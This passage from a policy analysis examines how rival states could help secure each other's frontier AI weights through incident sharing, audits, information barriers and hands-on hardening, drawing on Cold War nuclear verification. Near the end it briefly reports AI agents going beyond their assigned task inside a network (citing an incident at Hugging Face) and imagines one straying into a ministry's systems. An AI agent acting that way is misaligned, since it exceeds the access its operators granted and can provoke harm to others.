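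Where there are many incidents, an organisation can publish aggregate statistics instead. Mandiant reports each year how long intruders typically stay in its clients' networks before anyone notices, a figure that fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024. Defenders and spies can both see the overall trend from this figure, but not what happened to any one client. AI laboratories probably have too few serious break-ins to do this, unless they also count near misses.

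A neutral intermediary can collect the reports and pass on only what everyone needs. Since 1976, American pilots have sent accounts of their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details before publishing. Nuclear power companies have an international version, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which operators from East and West founded in Moscow in 1989, before the Cold War had ended. Its members exchange confidential reports on events at their plants.

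An intermediary for AI could mix incidents from several countries, so that B's spies wouldn't know which country a lesson came from. It could also check a claim that a company can't prove in public, as METR did to some extent when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. But its files would list the mistakes of every major AI laboratory, and spies from all sides would want them. Each laboratory could reduce this risk by removing the sensitive details before sending a report and keeping the original to itself.

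### China's rule on reporting software flaws

Some incidents result from flaws in software products, and telling Chinese companies about these flaws raises a legal difficulty. Since 1 September 2021, Chinese regulations have required makers of network products, including software, to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it, even if they haven't fixed it. The report must name the product and version and describe the flaw's technical characteristics.

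*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the industry ministry shares these reports with the national computer emergency team, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security. A year earlier, Microsoft had suggested that the rule probably explained why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. Neither source can show that a particular report led to a particular attack, but the rule gives the intelligence service an opportunity it is unlikely to ignore.

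An American laboratory might tell a Chinese one how thieves got in through an unrepaired flaw in software that both laboratories run. If the Chinese laboratory builds that software into a product, it has to report the flaw to the government within two days. If it only uses the software, the regulations encourage it to report but don't require it to, though a company that doesn't report promptly can still face consequences. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not also promptly told the government.

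The rule also makes a fair exchange difficult, because it forbids anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory could accept such details from an American one but couldn't lawfully share its own unless the American laboratory had made the flawed product.

Chinese officials can reply that American agencies keep some flaws too, as American policy on vulnerabilities allows. In 2017 the WannaCry attack locked computers at Chinese universities and petrol stations using a flaw that the National Security Agency (NSA) had used for years before somebody leaked its tools. The motives are comparable, but American agencies mostly keep flaws that they found or bought, and no general American law makes a company hand over an unrepaired flaw that a foreign partner has reported to it. This may not reassure Chinese companies, which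 remember Edward Snowden's documents describing how American technology companies passed customers' messages to the NSA under secret orders.

Each side could reasonably assume that any flaw it describes to the other's companies will reach the other's spies, so sharing would be safe only once a fix exists. Microsoft has moved toward this approach. It used to give security companies around the world, including Chinese ones, early notice of flaws in its products, sometimes with code showing how to exploit them. In 2025, after attacks on its SharePoint software, it stopped sending that code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. Those companies now receive a general description when the fix is released.

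Many of the most useful lessons avoid the problem because they concern mistakes, such as a forgotten account, a careless approval or a backup on the wrong server. These aren't product flaws, so the 48-hour rule doesn't apply. B's government may still learn of a mistake, but it can use that knowledge against A's other companies only if they have made the same one.

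## Joint audits and inspections

A laboratory can choose what to leave out when it reports a break-in, but it gives up most of that choice when it lets in auditors, who look for security flaws that no thief has exploited yet.

Suppose auditors from state A check a laboratory in state B against a published list of security measures such as RAND's level 3. They ask for a map of the network, the names of everyone who can copy the weights, and the rules that set off alarms, then record where the laboratory falls short. Their report might say that 31 people can copy the weights when the list allows 20, that a backup server holds an unencrypted copy, and that nobody checks the alarms on Sundays. B's managers need this report to know what to fix, but it could also give A's spies information that would otherwise take them a long time to gather. B can encrypt the server within days, but hiring and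 training people for the Sunday shift may take a year, and the report stays useful to spies until then.

The auditors also reveal information about their own side. If A's auditors spend two days on the backups and ten minutes on the fence, B's officers learn what worries A's specialists, and perhaps how A's spies prefer to break in.

### What an auditor can check

In an audit of controls, the auditor checks which protections exist and whether staff use them. Most commercial security audits work this way. The laboratory learns exactly what to fix, but the auditor has to see nearly everything.

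In an audit of outcomes, a test team tries to steal something and reports whether it succeeded. The laboratory doesn't have to explain its defences to anyone. The team still learns about the defences it runs into, and if it fails, it may be because the testers weren't very good.

Verification is narrower than assessment. The two sides agree on one claim, such as that no server holding the weights sends out more than 400 kilobytes an hour, and the inspector learns only whether it is true. In an example from Bucknall and colleagues, working out which data a developer trained on is an assessment, while checking the developer's claim that it used a particular dataset is verification. Because the laboratory has to prove only what it has already claimed, it can decide beforehand what its rival will learn.

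### Designing a check and carrying it out

Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors in a data centre could collect detailed information about the installed hardware and its vulnerabilities, and might also learn which security systems protect the site. They still judge verification research to be one of the more suitable subjects for rivals to work on together. They describe the danger as a risk of developing verification methods, but inspectors enter a real data centre mostly to test or use a method, and much of the development can happen elsewhere.

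American and Chinese engineers could, for example, build a meter for outgoing data and test it on a rented server that holds a published model. Each side might try to hide a backdoor in the meter, but neither would have to show or describe its laboratories to the other. Installing the meter in a working laboratory in Shanghai would reveal more, because the Chinese would have to show which cable to attach it to. Methods built into AI chips are riskier to develop together, since the engineers may need to know the chips in detail. Bucknall and colleagues mention proposals that avoid this by working with any chip.

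Both sides would probably trust a method more if they developed it together. The United States and the Soviet Union tried this in 1988 at each other's nuclear test sites. A 1974 treaty limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each country estimated the size of the other's tests from the seismic waves that reached distant stations. The hot rock under Nevada absorbs more of these waves than the rock under Kazakhstan, so a Soviet bomb looked bigger than an American bomb of the same size. American officials did not correct enough for this difference (van der Vink and Paine, 1993, *The Politics of Verification*), and between 1981 and 1990 they repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

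President Reagan wanted to measure the explosions on site. American engineers could do this by lowering an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the engineers calculated the yield from how fast it shortened. For an accurate estimate, they needed to know the type of rock, the bomb's position in its container and its distance from the cable. An error of one metre in that distance would change the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit.

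In May 1988 the two governments agreed to try the cable on one test in each country, an exercise they called the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists came to Nevada for the first test on 17 August, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan for the second in September. The Americans learned about Soviet geology as well as the yield of one bomb. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, an American involved said that his side had never seen Soviet yields before, and that the rock samples it brought home were its first Soviet geological data. In the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004), Wade, an American official who worked on the negotiations, said that both delegations included intelligence agents.

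The cable put the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which made it look like an American violation. Soviet seismic stations put it at 140. Van der Vink and Paine think distant stations would have been about as accurate as the cable if the two sides had exchanged the yields of a few past tests. They suspect that some American officials preferred the cable because it could not be used to police a complete test ban, which those officials opposed. A state may likewise insist on sending inspectors into a rival's AI laboratory because it wants access for its spies or hopes the rival will refuse.

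The experiment broke the deadlock over the treaty. In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a protocol that let each side use the cable at the other's tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and inspect the sites of tests above 35. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) warned that Soviet intelligence might use the inspections to learn about American weapons and to approach American inspectors in the Soviet Union. The committee considered several of the protocol's rules essential to guard against this. The host could escort visitors at all times, limit their travel and contacts, and search their equipment, baggage and post. Both sides also had to use "anti-intrusiveness devices", meant to stop the measuring equipment from picking up signals that might reveal a bomb's design. In September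 the committee found that the government had not completed a full assessment of the risks.

The Americans never got to use the cable on a Soviet weapon test under the treaty. The protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) allowed measurement only of tests held at least 200 days after the treaty took effect on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had held its last test that October. The United States went on testing until 1992, so only Moscow still had tests to measure.

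Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the experiment's main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The later cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories began there, and that cooperation is Ding's main example of specialists building trust through technical work.

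### Managed access

Managed access rules let inspectors confirm an agreed fact while limiting what else they see. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States and China have both joined, contains such rules for short-notice inspections. The host may cover equipment, log off computers and put away sensitive papers, and may ask inspectors to pick some rooms at random instead of seeing them all. No state has requested one of these inspections, so nobody knows how well the rules would work when one side seriously suspects the other.

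Hosts could lead inspectors through an AI laboratory along a fixed route, cover the screens and let them choose which racks of computers to open. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes limiting data centre inspections to randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. If 5 of 100 racks had been tampered with, inspectors who opened 20 at random would have about a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

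Sampling works less well for weight security, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy. Inspectors who look at 20 servers out of 100 will miss a single forgotten backup four times out of five. They would still notice a laboratory that neglected security everywhere.

Even with covers and escorts, visitors would see roughly how many guards there are, what kind of locks the doors have and how large the site is, although satellite pictures may already show its size. Physical inspection needs no new technology, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but notes that inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites earlier researchers who thought the most demanding audits, which include cutting open sample chips and watching constantly for deception, were not yet feasible.

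Foreign inspectors may have less access to the most important sites. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would rely more on automated checks at sensitive sites and let foreign inspectors see less of them. A building that holds unpublished frontier weights would surely count as sensitive. Governments may also not care enough to accept the trouble and expense of inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) gives this as a reason to expect less from AI treaties than from nuclear ones, though it says the difference may shrink as the risks become more pressing.

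### Information barriers

An information barrier is a device or procedure that measures something secret and reports only an agreed result. Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on one from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries were considering whether to place plutonium from their weapons under permanent international monitoring, including plutonium still in its secret shape. The IAEA had to confirm that the containers held weapons plutonium without learning anything about bomb design, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to share.

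The project's experts first looked for an instrument that could measure the plutonium freely without being able to extract any secrets, but they found none, according to Thomas Shea in *The Trilateral Initiative*. Shea ran the IAEA's office for the project, so he had an interest in presenting it well. The experts settled on an instrument that did extract secrets but kept them behind a barrier. It measured the gamma rays and neutrons coming out of a sealed container to check that plutonium was present, that there was at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as in Russian and American weapons, and that the mass was above an agreed minimum. The inspectors saw only "pass" or "fail", not the exact mass.

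The host worries that such a machine will leak the secret, and the inspector worries that it will show "pass" whatever is in the container. Inspectors would like to take the machine apart after use, but the host can't allow this because the secret may still be in its memory. One answer is to build several identical machines to a simple, open design and let the inspectors choose one to use and another to take home and examine.

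American engineers demonstrated a working system to Russian and IAEA experts at Los Alamos in June 1999. By late 2001 the three parties were close to a model agreement and had mostly settled how to start at one storage site in each country. Then the new governments of Bush and Putin lost interest. In 2002 the parties closed the project, called it a success, and left each state to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA. Those negotiations never took place, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. Russian and American scientists later built a joint prototype and demonstrated it in 2009, but inspectors never used it to monitor weapons plutonium under an agreement.

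An information barrier for an AI laboratory could be simpler, because counting the data that leaves a server is much easier than weighing plutonium through a steel container. A counter on the outgoing line would show only whether traffic had stayed below the agreed limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions joint monitoring of a data centre's network traffic as a way to reduce the risk of someone improperly moving model weights out, but does not work out the details.

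The two sides would need to fix the questions in advance, because an inspector who could ask whether the limit is below 800 kilobytes, then whether it is below 400, and so on, could quickly find the exact figure. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility among 1,024. The two sides would also need to allow for error. If the Americans had connected the cable in Nevada to a light that came on at 150 kilotons, the light would have signaled a violation that the Americans themselves believed had not happened.

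A larger problem is that the counter measures only the line it sits on, so A can't tell whether B's laboratory has a second line or a copy of the weights in another building. The Trilateral Initiative's answer to a similar problem was to monitor everything that entered or left the site and let inspectors walk through once a year under managed access. Doing the same at an AI laboratory would mean showing a rival the whole network.

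### Sensors that both sides have agreed

Under the Open Skies Treaty, members flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and took pictures. They could use only certified sensors with limited resolution, about 30 centimetres for ordinary cameras, which is enough to tell a tank from a lorry. The host country could inspect the aircraft before it took off or insist on supplying its own. Unlike inspectors using an information barrier, the visitors kept every picture, and the treaty protected the host by limiting how much detail the cameras could record. Members made well over a thousand flights before the United States left in 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted some of them. Russia left in 2021.

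Data centres already have security cameras, so the technology is not an obstacle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that international inspectors would probably install their own cameras to show that nobody was removing or changing the chips. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), cameras could also show that nobody had tampered with other verification equipment. The host state could examine the cameras first, fix their field of view and choose a resolution too low to read a screen.

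A would still learn when people come and go, which could help someone plan a break-in. B could reduce this risk by releasing the pictures a month late, if A only needed to know that nobody had moved the machines. Cameras suit agreements about chips better than agreements about weights, because an employee stealing a file looks the same on film as one working late.

### Neutral auditors

B could let in auditors from a third country or an international body, who would tell A only their conclusion. Bucknall and colleagues propose research on how third parties could check a developer's security without access to the weights, with nuclear inspections as a precedent.

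A neutral auditor still sees what a rival's auditor would see, so B's secrets depend on whether the auditor's staff keep them. B would remember that in 1999 American newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi security communications. The Trilateral Initiative did not rely on neutrality alone, and kept even the IAEA's inspectors behind the information barrier.

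Many companies already hire an accredited firm to check them against ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security, and show customers the certificate but not the report. This reveals little to outsiders, but the certificate shows mostly that a company manages its security in an orderly way. An auditor of a frontier laboratory would need skills that few people have outside the laboratories and the intelligence services, and it is hard to think of a body with those skills that both Washington and Beijing would trust.

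It might be cheaper for each country to use its own auditors and let the other check how good they are. Specialists from A could watch B's auditors inspect an invented laboratory containing deliberate mistakes. A would learn whether the auditors can find mistakes, but not whether they report honestly on B's real laboratories.

### Cryptographic proofs and secure chips

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement about a computation is true without revealing anything else. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) applies such proofs to AI audits. A company could prove, for example, that an approved model produced a particular answer from approved data. It would first publish a commitment, a short code that ties it to one model without revealing the weights, and then prove that this model produced the answer.

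Researchers have made such proofs for small models, but for frontier models the extra computing and delay are still orders of magnitude too great to be commercially viable, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). None of the four companies whose products the paper examined offered such proofs.

Even a proof that took little computing would not settle whether a laboratory is secure, because security depends on locks, guards and honest staff as well as on computation. B could keep its record of outgoing traffic secret and still prove to A that the recorded traffic never exceeds the limit. This would take far less computing than a proof about a frontier model. But A would know only that the record satisfies the rule, and B might have left something out of it.

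Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that keeps data encrypted in memory and can sign a statement of which program is running inside. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a protocol in which a developer loads a model into such an area and an auditor loads the tests. The chip runs the tests and signs the results, so neither has to trust the other with the model or the tests. A laboratory could use the same feature to show that it keeps its weights encrypted and runs only approved software on them. A rival state would learn what kind of chip and which software the laboratory uses, and little else.

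B owns the machine and could tamper with it. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment extract secret keys from the secure areas of current Intel and AMD processors. With such keys B could sign false statements. B might also suspect that American intelligence can get into these chips, since American companies designed them. So secure chips can help a developer and an auditor who have some legal recourse against each other, but at present they give rival states only weak evidence.

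### Proving that criminals can't steal the weights

Suppose state A asks state B to show that one of B's laboratories could hold off a criminal gang. They can use RAND's definition of a level 3 attacker, which is a group of about ten people with several months and $1 million.

If A's auditors review the controls at B's laboratory, they get a thorough answer but also learn details that would help A's spies break in, so B will probably refuse. B might let its own auditors do the review and send A a one-sentence result, but A would have little reason to believe it.

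A test of outcomes fits the question better, because A wants to know whether a gang would succeed but doesn't need to know why it would fail. The two governments could agree on a list of security companies, and B could hire ten people from one of them for four months. The laboratory would put a marked dummy file next to the real weights, with the same size and protection, and the testers would try to get it out. Since criminals may have help from inside, the testers could start with an ordinary employee's account. They would tell A only whether they got the file, and give B the full report.

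One failed attempt proves little. If each team has a chance *p* of succeeding, five independent teams all fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁵, which drops below 5 per cent only when *p* is above about 0.45. So after five failures in a row, A could be fairly confident only that a gang like this would succeed less than about 45 per cent of the time. It would take about thirty failures to bring that down to 10 per cent, and no laboratory will accept thirty teams. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes another limit in tests of AI models, where testers look only for threats they already know about. Criminals also get better tools every few months, so B would have to repeat the test.

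The two sides could partly make up for this by adding one verified claim. An information barrier on the outgoing line could let A confirm that the server holding the weights never sends out more than 400 kilobytes an hour. A gang that broke in despite the tests would then still need centuries to copy a one-terabyte model through that line. A would have to take B's word that there was no other line, but the test team would have spent four months looking for one.

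| Type of audit | What the auditor has to see | What A learns if the laboratory passes | What A learns if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Nearly all the defences | How the laboratory protects its weights | Which gaps to use |
| Outcomes | The defences the testers run into | One gang-sized team failed | A gang could get in, and so could A's spies |
| One claim | The thing the claim is about | That the claim is true | That one protection is missing |

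The last column assumes that A hears about failures at once. B would do better to get A to agree that B can fix what the testers find and repeat the test before A hears anything. Reporting a pass is also much less dangerous for B than it may seem, because it shows only that ten people with $1 million failed, and A's intelligence service has far more people and money.

A's intelligence service has a different worry, that the testers will find tools its own spies left behind. Ten skilled people searching a laboratory's network for months may well find one, and they would have to report it to B. A's government could try to steer them away from that server, but if B noticed, it would not trust later audits. A therefore has to accept, before an honest audit starts, that it may lose an operation it can't tell the testers about.

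## Hands-on hardening of particular systems

An auditor who finds an unencrypted backup can report it and leave, but an engineer who fixes it has to log in to the server, work out which programs use the backup, and make a change that stays in place after the visit. Hands-on hardening can protect a laboratory faster than the other forms of help because nobody has to wait for a manager to act on a report, but it has greater drawbacks for both sides.

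Suppose engineers from state A spend a month in one of state B's laboratories, limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the model weights. They have to learn where every outgoing network connection runs and who uses it. B could hide a spare connection from an auditor, but if it hides one from the engineers, data can still leave through it without limit. B's staff learn things that a course based on a fictional laboratory leaves out, such as what an experienced defender checks first and which products they refuse to install.

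A is also more likely to lose access by hardening B's systems itself than by publishing a guide, which B's managers might ignore for years. A's engineers close the holes themselves, and they may close some that A's spies are using, because an intelligence service seldom tells engineers where it has got in.

### Fear of what the helpers leave behind

B has to worry that A's engineers or equipment will give A a new way into its systems, and states have given each other good reason to. In the 1980s American officials found that Soviet builders had hidden listening devices in the structure of the new US embassy in Moscow. In 2002 newspapers reported that Chinese officials had found more than 20 bugs in a Boeing 767 that American companies had refitted for President Jiang Zemin. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe the NSA intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers,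 adding surveillance tools and sending it on. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over an alleged backdoor in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors.

B can settle the question by inspection only when the equipment is simple. B's engineers can take a lock apart, but an AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and a program that updates itself can change after they check it.

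A also takes a risk when it supplies equipment, because B can take apart an alarm that A uses at home. If somebody steals B's weights a year later, B will probably suspect the people A sent, even if they did honest work.

### American work at Russian nuclear sites

The United States did this kind of work in Russia for about twenty years. The Soviet Union had protected its nuclear material largely by watching the workers and punishing them severely. After it collapsed, Russia had an estimated 600 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Many of the locks were poor, and workers were often paid late. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the Energy Department had spent about $1.3 billion by September 2006 on protecting nuclear material in Russia and some other countries. The Energy and Defense Departments had together spent another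 $920 million securing Russian warheads.

The first improvements were simple. The Americans bricked up windows, fitted stronger doors and had sites require two people to be present whenever anyone handled the material. At Mayak, a plutonium plant, they laid one-ton interlocking concrete blocks over trenches that held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. Such improvements are among the easiest kinds of help from a rival to check, although a building can also hide microphones, as the embassy in Moscow did.

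Cameras, motion detectors and computerised inventories came later. At warhead sites, the first phase cost about $1 million per site and needed little study, while the second cost about $10 million and needed a detailed assessment of the site's weaknesses. American officials considered theft by employees the greatest threat to the material, and most of the protection against it came in the second phase, which required more access to the sites.

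Russia opened some sites more than others. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) reported that American teams could enter all 36 buildings that held naval fuel and 78 of the 89 civilian ones, but only 34 of the 127 in the nuclear weapons complex. Secrecy doesn't fully explain these differences. The Russian Navy asked for help with its warheads in 1998, and GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) found that the Americans had since improved security at 33 of its 36 sites, including piers where crews load nuclear weapons onto submarines. But the defence ministry directorate responsible for the main warhead stores wouldn't say how many there were or where they were.

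Access also depended partly on what Russia had already admitted. The Americans got good access to two chemical weapons stores, which officials attributed to Russia having declared its stockpile and let in international inspectors. Russia's health ministry kept the Americans out of five biological institutes because, according to American officials, it feared that accepting help would amount to admitting that the institutes had worked on Soviet biological weapons. A Chinese AI company might similarly accept help at a data centre it advertises, while a secret military laboratory can't ask for help without revealing that it exists.

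Washington also set limits, and in January 2003 it stopped most help to sites that support deployed weapons, because better security might make Russian forces more effective. Of the 33 naval sites it had already improved, 24 were of this kind. Helping a laboratory whose models serve both the public and the army would raise the same objection.

### Confirming work behind closed doors

The Energy Department wanted access to buildings so that its people could identify the material, design suitable protection, check the installation and see that Russian staff used the equipment as intended. At Tomsk-7, a site in the weapons complex, a team installed its equipment without verifying the material and ended up protecting material that was of little use for making a bomb. In September 1999 the department suspended new work at six weapons sites that refused to let its people in, although the two countries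 had already signed agreements on ways to work at such sites without access.

In January 2000 the department began considering substitutes for visits. A site could provide photographs and videotapes from before and after the work, let one American in to look, or have its director sign a certificate. The department would pay only when it received the agreed evidence. In 2003, GAO found that the department had used video and photographs to assess only part of one building, at the Snezhinsk weapons laboratory. By 2007, according to GAO, substitutes such as remote video had allowed work at some previously closed buildings. The weapons complex had 41 buildings with finished improvements in September 2006, up from 14 in January 2003, although the department counted parts of some large buildings separately.

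Other arrangements probably made the work easier to accept, though the evidence is indirect. The Americans increasingly used Russian equipment, mainly because the sites could repair it, but this also gave Russian officers less reason to fear hidden microphones. Russian law required officials to certify foreign equipment before a nuclear site used it, which gave them a chance to examine it. The Defense Department tested its systems at a centre near Moscow, away from any warheads. At a plant in Novosibirsk, the Americans helped replace nine dilapidated storage buildings with a new one, so they had less need to understand the old ones. A September 2001 agreement listed who could visit, how often and for how long. It did little to give the Americans access to more buildings, and the Russian ministry used the list to turn away GAO's auditors.

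Two Russian plants that assemble and dismantle warheads stayed closed to the Americans. In November 2004 the United States showed senior Russian officials its own assembly plant, Pantex in Texas, but Rosatom, the agency that had replaced the ministry, did not open its plants in return. Rosatom also turned down help that required no access, a system of cameras meant to show Russian officials whether their own guards were doing their jobs. The Energy Department had already bought 367 cameras, which sat in storage.

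Visits also showed whether the improvements lasted. At one site the Americans completed their work in 1998 but couldn't return until 2002, when they found the equipment in severe disrepair. Repairs cost about $800,000. Auditors allowed into other sites saw an unattended open gate and guards who ignored a metal detector.

Russia ended most of the cooperation in 2014, after it annexed Crimea. HSToday, a security news outlet, reports that by then the sites had generally become better at maintaining their systems, though some concerns remained. It also reports that little specific information about their condition has come out since American staff lost access. An AI laboratory changes its software far more often than a plutonium store changes its fences, so A would know even less about whether its work in B was still effective.

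The American work in China before the 2008 Olympics was also partly hands-on and improved security at 11 facilities near the venues, according to Hecker. Both sides had a deadline and feared terrorism, and the materials revealed little about China's weapons.

Similar help with AI would probably hinder A's spies more than the nuclear record suggests. American intelligence wanted to know about Russian warheads and had little need to steal Russian plutonium, so a better vault door hindered it only slightly. In an AI laboratory, spies may want the same files as thieves, so protecting those files from theft could also hinder spying.

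### Helping without going in

Four lighter arrangements avoid some of these drawbacks. If the help works, though, all of them still shut out A's spies, unless they are good enough to get past the new defenses.

In the first, B installs the equipment itself. A then never sees the layout, and its engineers can't plant anything, although the equipment could still contain something hidden. But A can't easily tell what happened to the equipment. In 1997 the Defense Department began giving Russia 123 kilometres of fencing for warhead stores, which the Russian military agreed to put up at its own expense. By spring 2002 the military had reported installing 42 kilometres, but hadn't said where. At Sarov, Russia's main weapons design laboratory, local staff fitted American parts in buildings that the Americans couldn't enter. American reviewers saw some improvement but judged the risk of theft still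 high. AI laboratories have better engineers than most fence builders do, but installing a complicated product well takes its own skill, and people who lack it may not notice their mistakes.

A and B could instead agree to use only open-source tools, whose code anybody can read, and have specialists from both sides review them. This makes hidden access harder to plant, though still possible, and requires neither side to describe its laboratories. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression program used on many Linux computers. A contributor had planted it after spending more than two years winning the maintainer's trust. Part of the malicious code was in the packages people downloaded but not in the public source files, so reviewers who read only those files would have missed it. To guard against this, A and B could each build the program from the same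 source and check that the results are identical.

The joint review shows each side roughly how good the other's reviewers are at finding flaws, and one side may keep quiet about a flaw it would rather exploit. Reviewing the programs also doesn't check the chips they run on.

A third country could supply the equipment, so that A's engineers never see B's laboratory and B's never watch them work. B then has to trust the supplier and anyone with influence over it. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than 100 countries. Switzerland's neutrality helped sell the machines, though the Soviet Union and China never bought them. Since newspapers revealed the secret in 2020, Beijing is unlikely to trust a supplier just because it comes from a neutral country.

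Finally, A could pay for B's security work without taking part in it. B would choose its own equipment and engineers, so it wouldn't have to fear hidden access, and A's techniques would stay secret. But A wouldn't know how B had spent the money. Before it adopted stricter rules, the Energy Department spent about $1 million on a building at Snezhinsk that its staff had never entered. Money would also matter less to a Chinese AI laboratory today than it did to Russia in the 1990s. By September 2006 a senior Rosatom official was saying that Russia no longer needed American help and found it easier to pay for its own security.

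### Lending a model that finds software flaws

A can now offer B hands-on help without engineers by providing an AI model that searches B's code for flaws. Companies already restrict the most capable of these models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to a group of technology companies and other organisations that maintain widely used software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools, but did not release that version to the public.

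In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the first of its models to reach that class. It limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services directly in mainland China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused customers that Chinese companies control. To use either company's model for defence, a Chinese laboratory would need an exception from the company and, in practice, from the American government.

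An exception could take several forms, which differ in what each side's intelligence service might gain.

| How A shares the model | What B's spies could gain | What A's spies could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gives B a copy | An offensive tool with no limits on its use | Very little |
| Lets B send code to A's servers | Flaws in any code B sends | B's code and a list of its flaws |
| Puts it on a sealed machine in B's laboratory | Flaws in any code B feeds it, and perhaps the model itself | Very little, unless the machine has a hidden way out |
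| Runs it at home and sends B the repairs | Clues to the flaws that A has repaired | Early knowledge of the flaws |

A can't easily allow repairs while forbidding attacks. To tell a real flaw from a false alarm, the model often has to work out how an attacker would use it, and may write a working attack as proof. Returning only repaired code wouldn't prevent attacks, because the repairs reveal the flaws. The service also can't easily verify whose code it receives. B's spies could submit a program that runs American power stations and claim it belongs to the laboratory.

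If only B's laboratory runs a program, finding a flaw in it gives B no weapon against A, but it gives A's intelligence service a weapon against B if the search takes place on A's servers. If both countries run the program, A would do better to search for flaws itself and send B the repairs once A's own companies have installed them. A can share the results fairly safely this way, but it can't lend B the model and ensure that B uses it only for defence.

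If B already has a model that is nearly as good, A gives away only the difference in capability by lending its own, but the loan is also less useful to B. Either way, B's engineers have to install the repairs, so a model that finds 500 flaws in a week helps little if they can fix only 20.

An AI agent working inside B's network might also go beyond its task, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. If an American AI agent strayed from a Chinese laboratory's network into a Chinese ministry's, Beijing might take it for spying.

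### When terrorists are about to steal the weights

Hands-on help is easiest to justify in an emergency. Suppose state A learns that a terrorist group has bribed an administrator at state B's laboratory and will, within two days, copy a model that could help it make a biological weapon. B's staff can't find all the accounts the group controls, and training or a new standard would come too late. By helping, A would lose some of its intelligence access and reveal some of its techniques, but it would lose far more if the group got the model.

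In most cases B has a simpler remedy. Unlike plutonium, an AI system can be shut down, so B can disconnect its servers, delete the spare copies of the weights and lock one encrypted copy in a safe. The laboratory might lose some weeks of work, but B wouldn't need foreign help. It would need help only if it couldn't shut the system down, perhaps because hospitals or the armed forces depended on the model, or if it didn't know where all the copies were. An administrator who controlled the keys and alarms could also make it hard for B to trust its own search.

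B would also need a reason to believe the warning, since A's spies could invent a terrorist group to get inside. A could name the administrator to make its warning more credible, but that might expose its source.

The two governments would have to agree on limits beforehand, because they couldn't negotiate them in two days. B would have to request the help and be able to end it at any time. A would send a few specialists B had already approved, and they would work on one system for a fixed time, such as 72 hours. They would sit beside B's engineers and tell them what to type, without touching a keyboard or connecting their own equipment. B would supply the computers and install only tools that both sides had reviewed. Both sides would watch the work, and B would keep the only recording.

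The visiting specialists would still remember what they saw, so after the emergency B would need to move the weights to new machines, change every key and password, and redesign the network. B would also have to promise not to detain the specialists if the search turned up tools that A's spies had left.

These limits would slow the work, since dictating commands takes longer than typing them. If time runs short, B should decide which limits to relax, because B takes the greater risk by letting a rival into the room.

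## Which kinds of help rivals could trade while still spying

Hands-on hardening protects a laboratory most but has the greatest drawbacks for both sides. The other forms of help have smaller drawbacks, and most of them protect less. The table rates each form as state A would usually give it to a laboratory in state B.

| Form of help | Disclosure cost to A | Access cost to A | What A learns about B | Protection B gains |
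|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published standards | Low: B's spies can read them anyway | Low: many managers don't act on them | Almost nothing: nobody visits or asks questions | Low to moderate: they cover the basics but leave the work to B |
| Advice and training | Moderate: instructors draw on their own work | Moderate: trainees get better at finding any intruder | A little: questions hint at B's weak points | Moderate: staff gain skills but have to apply them alone |
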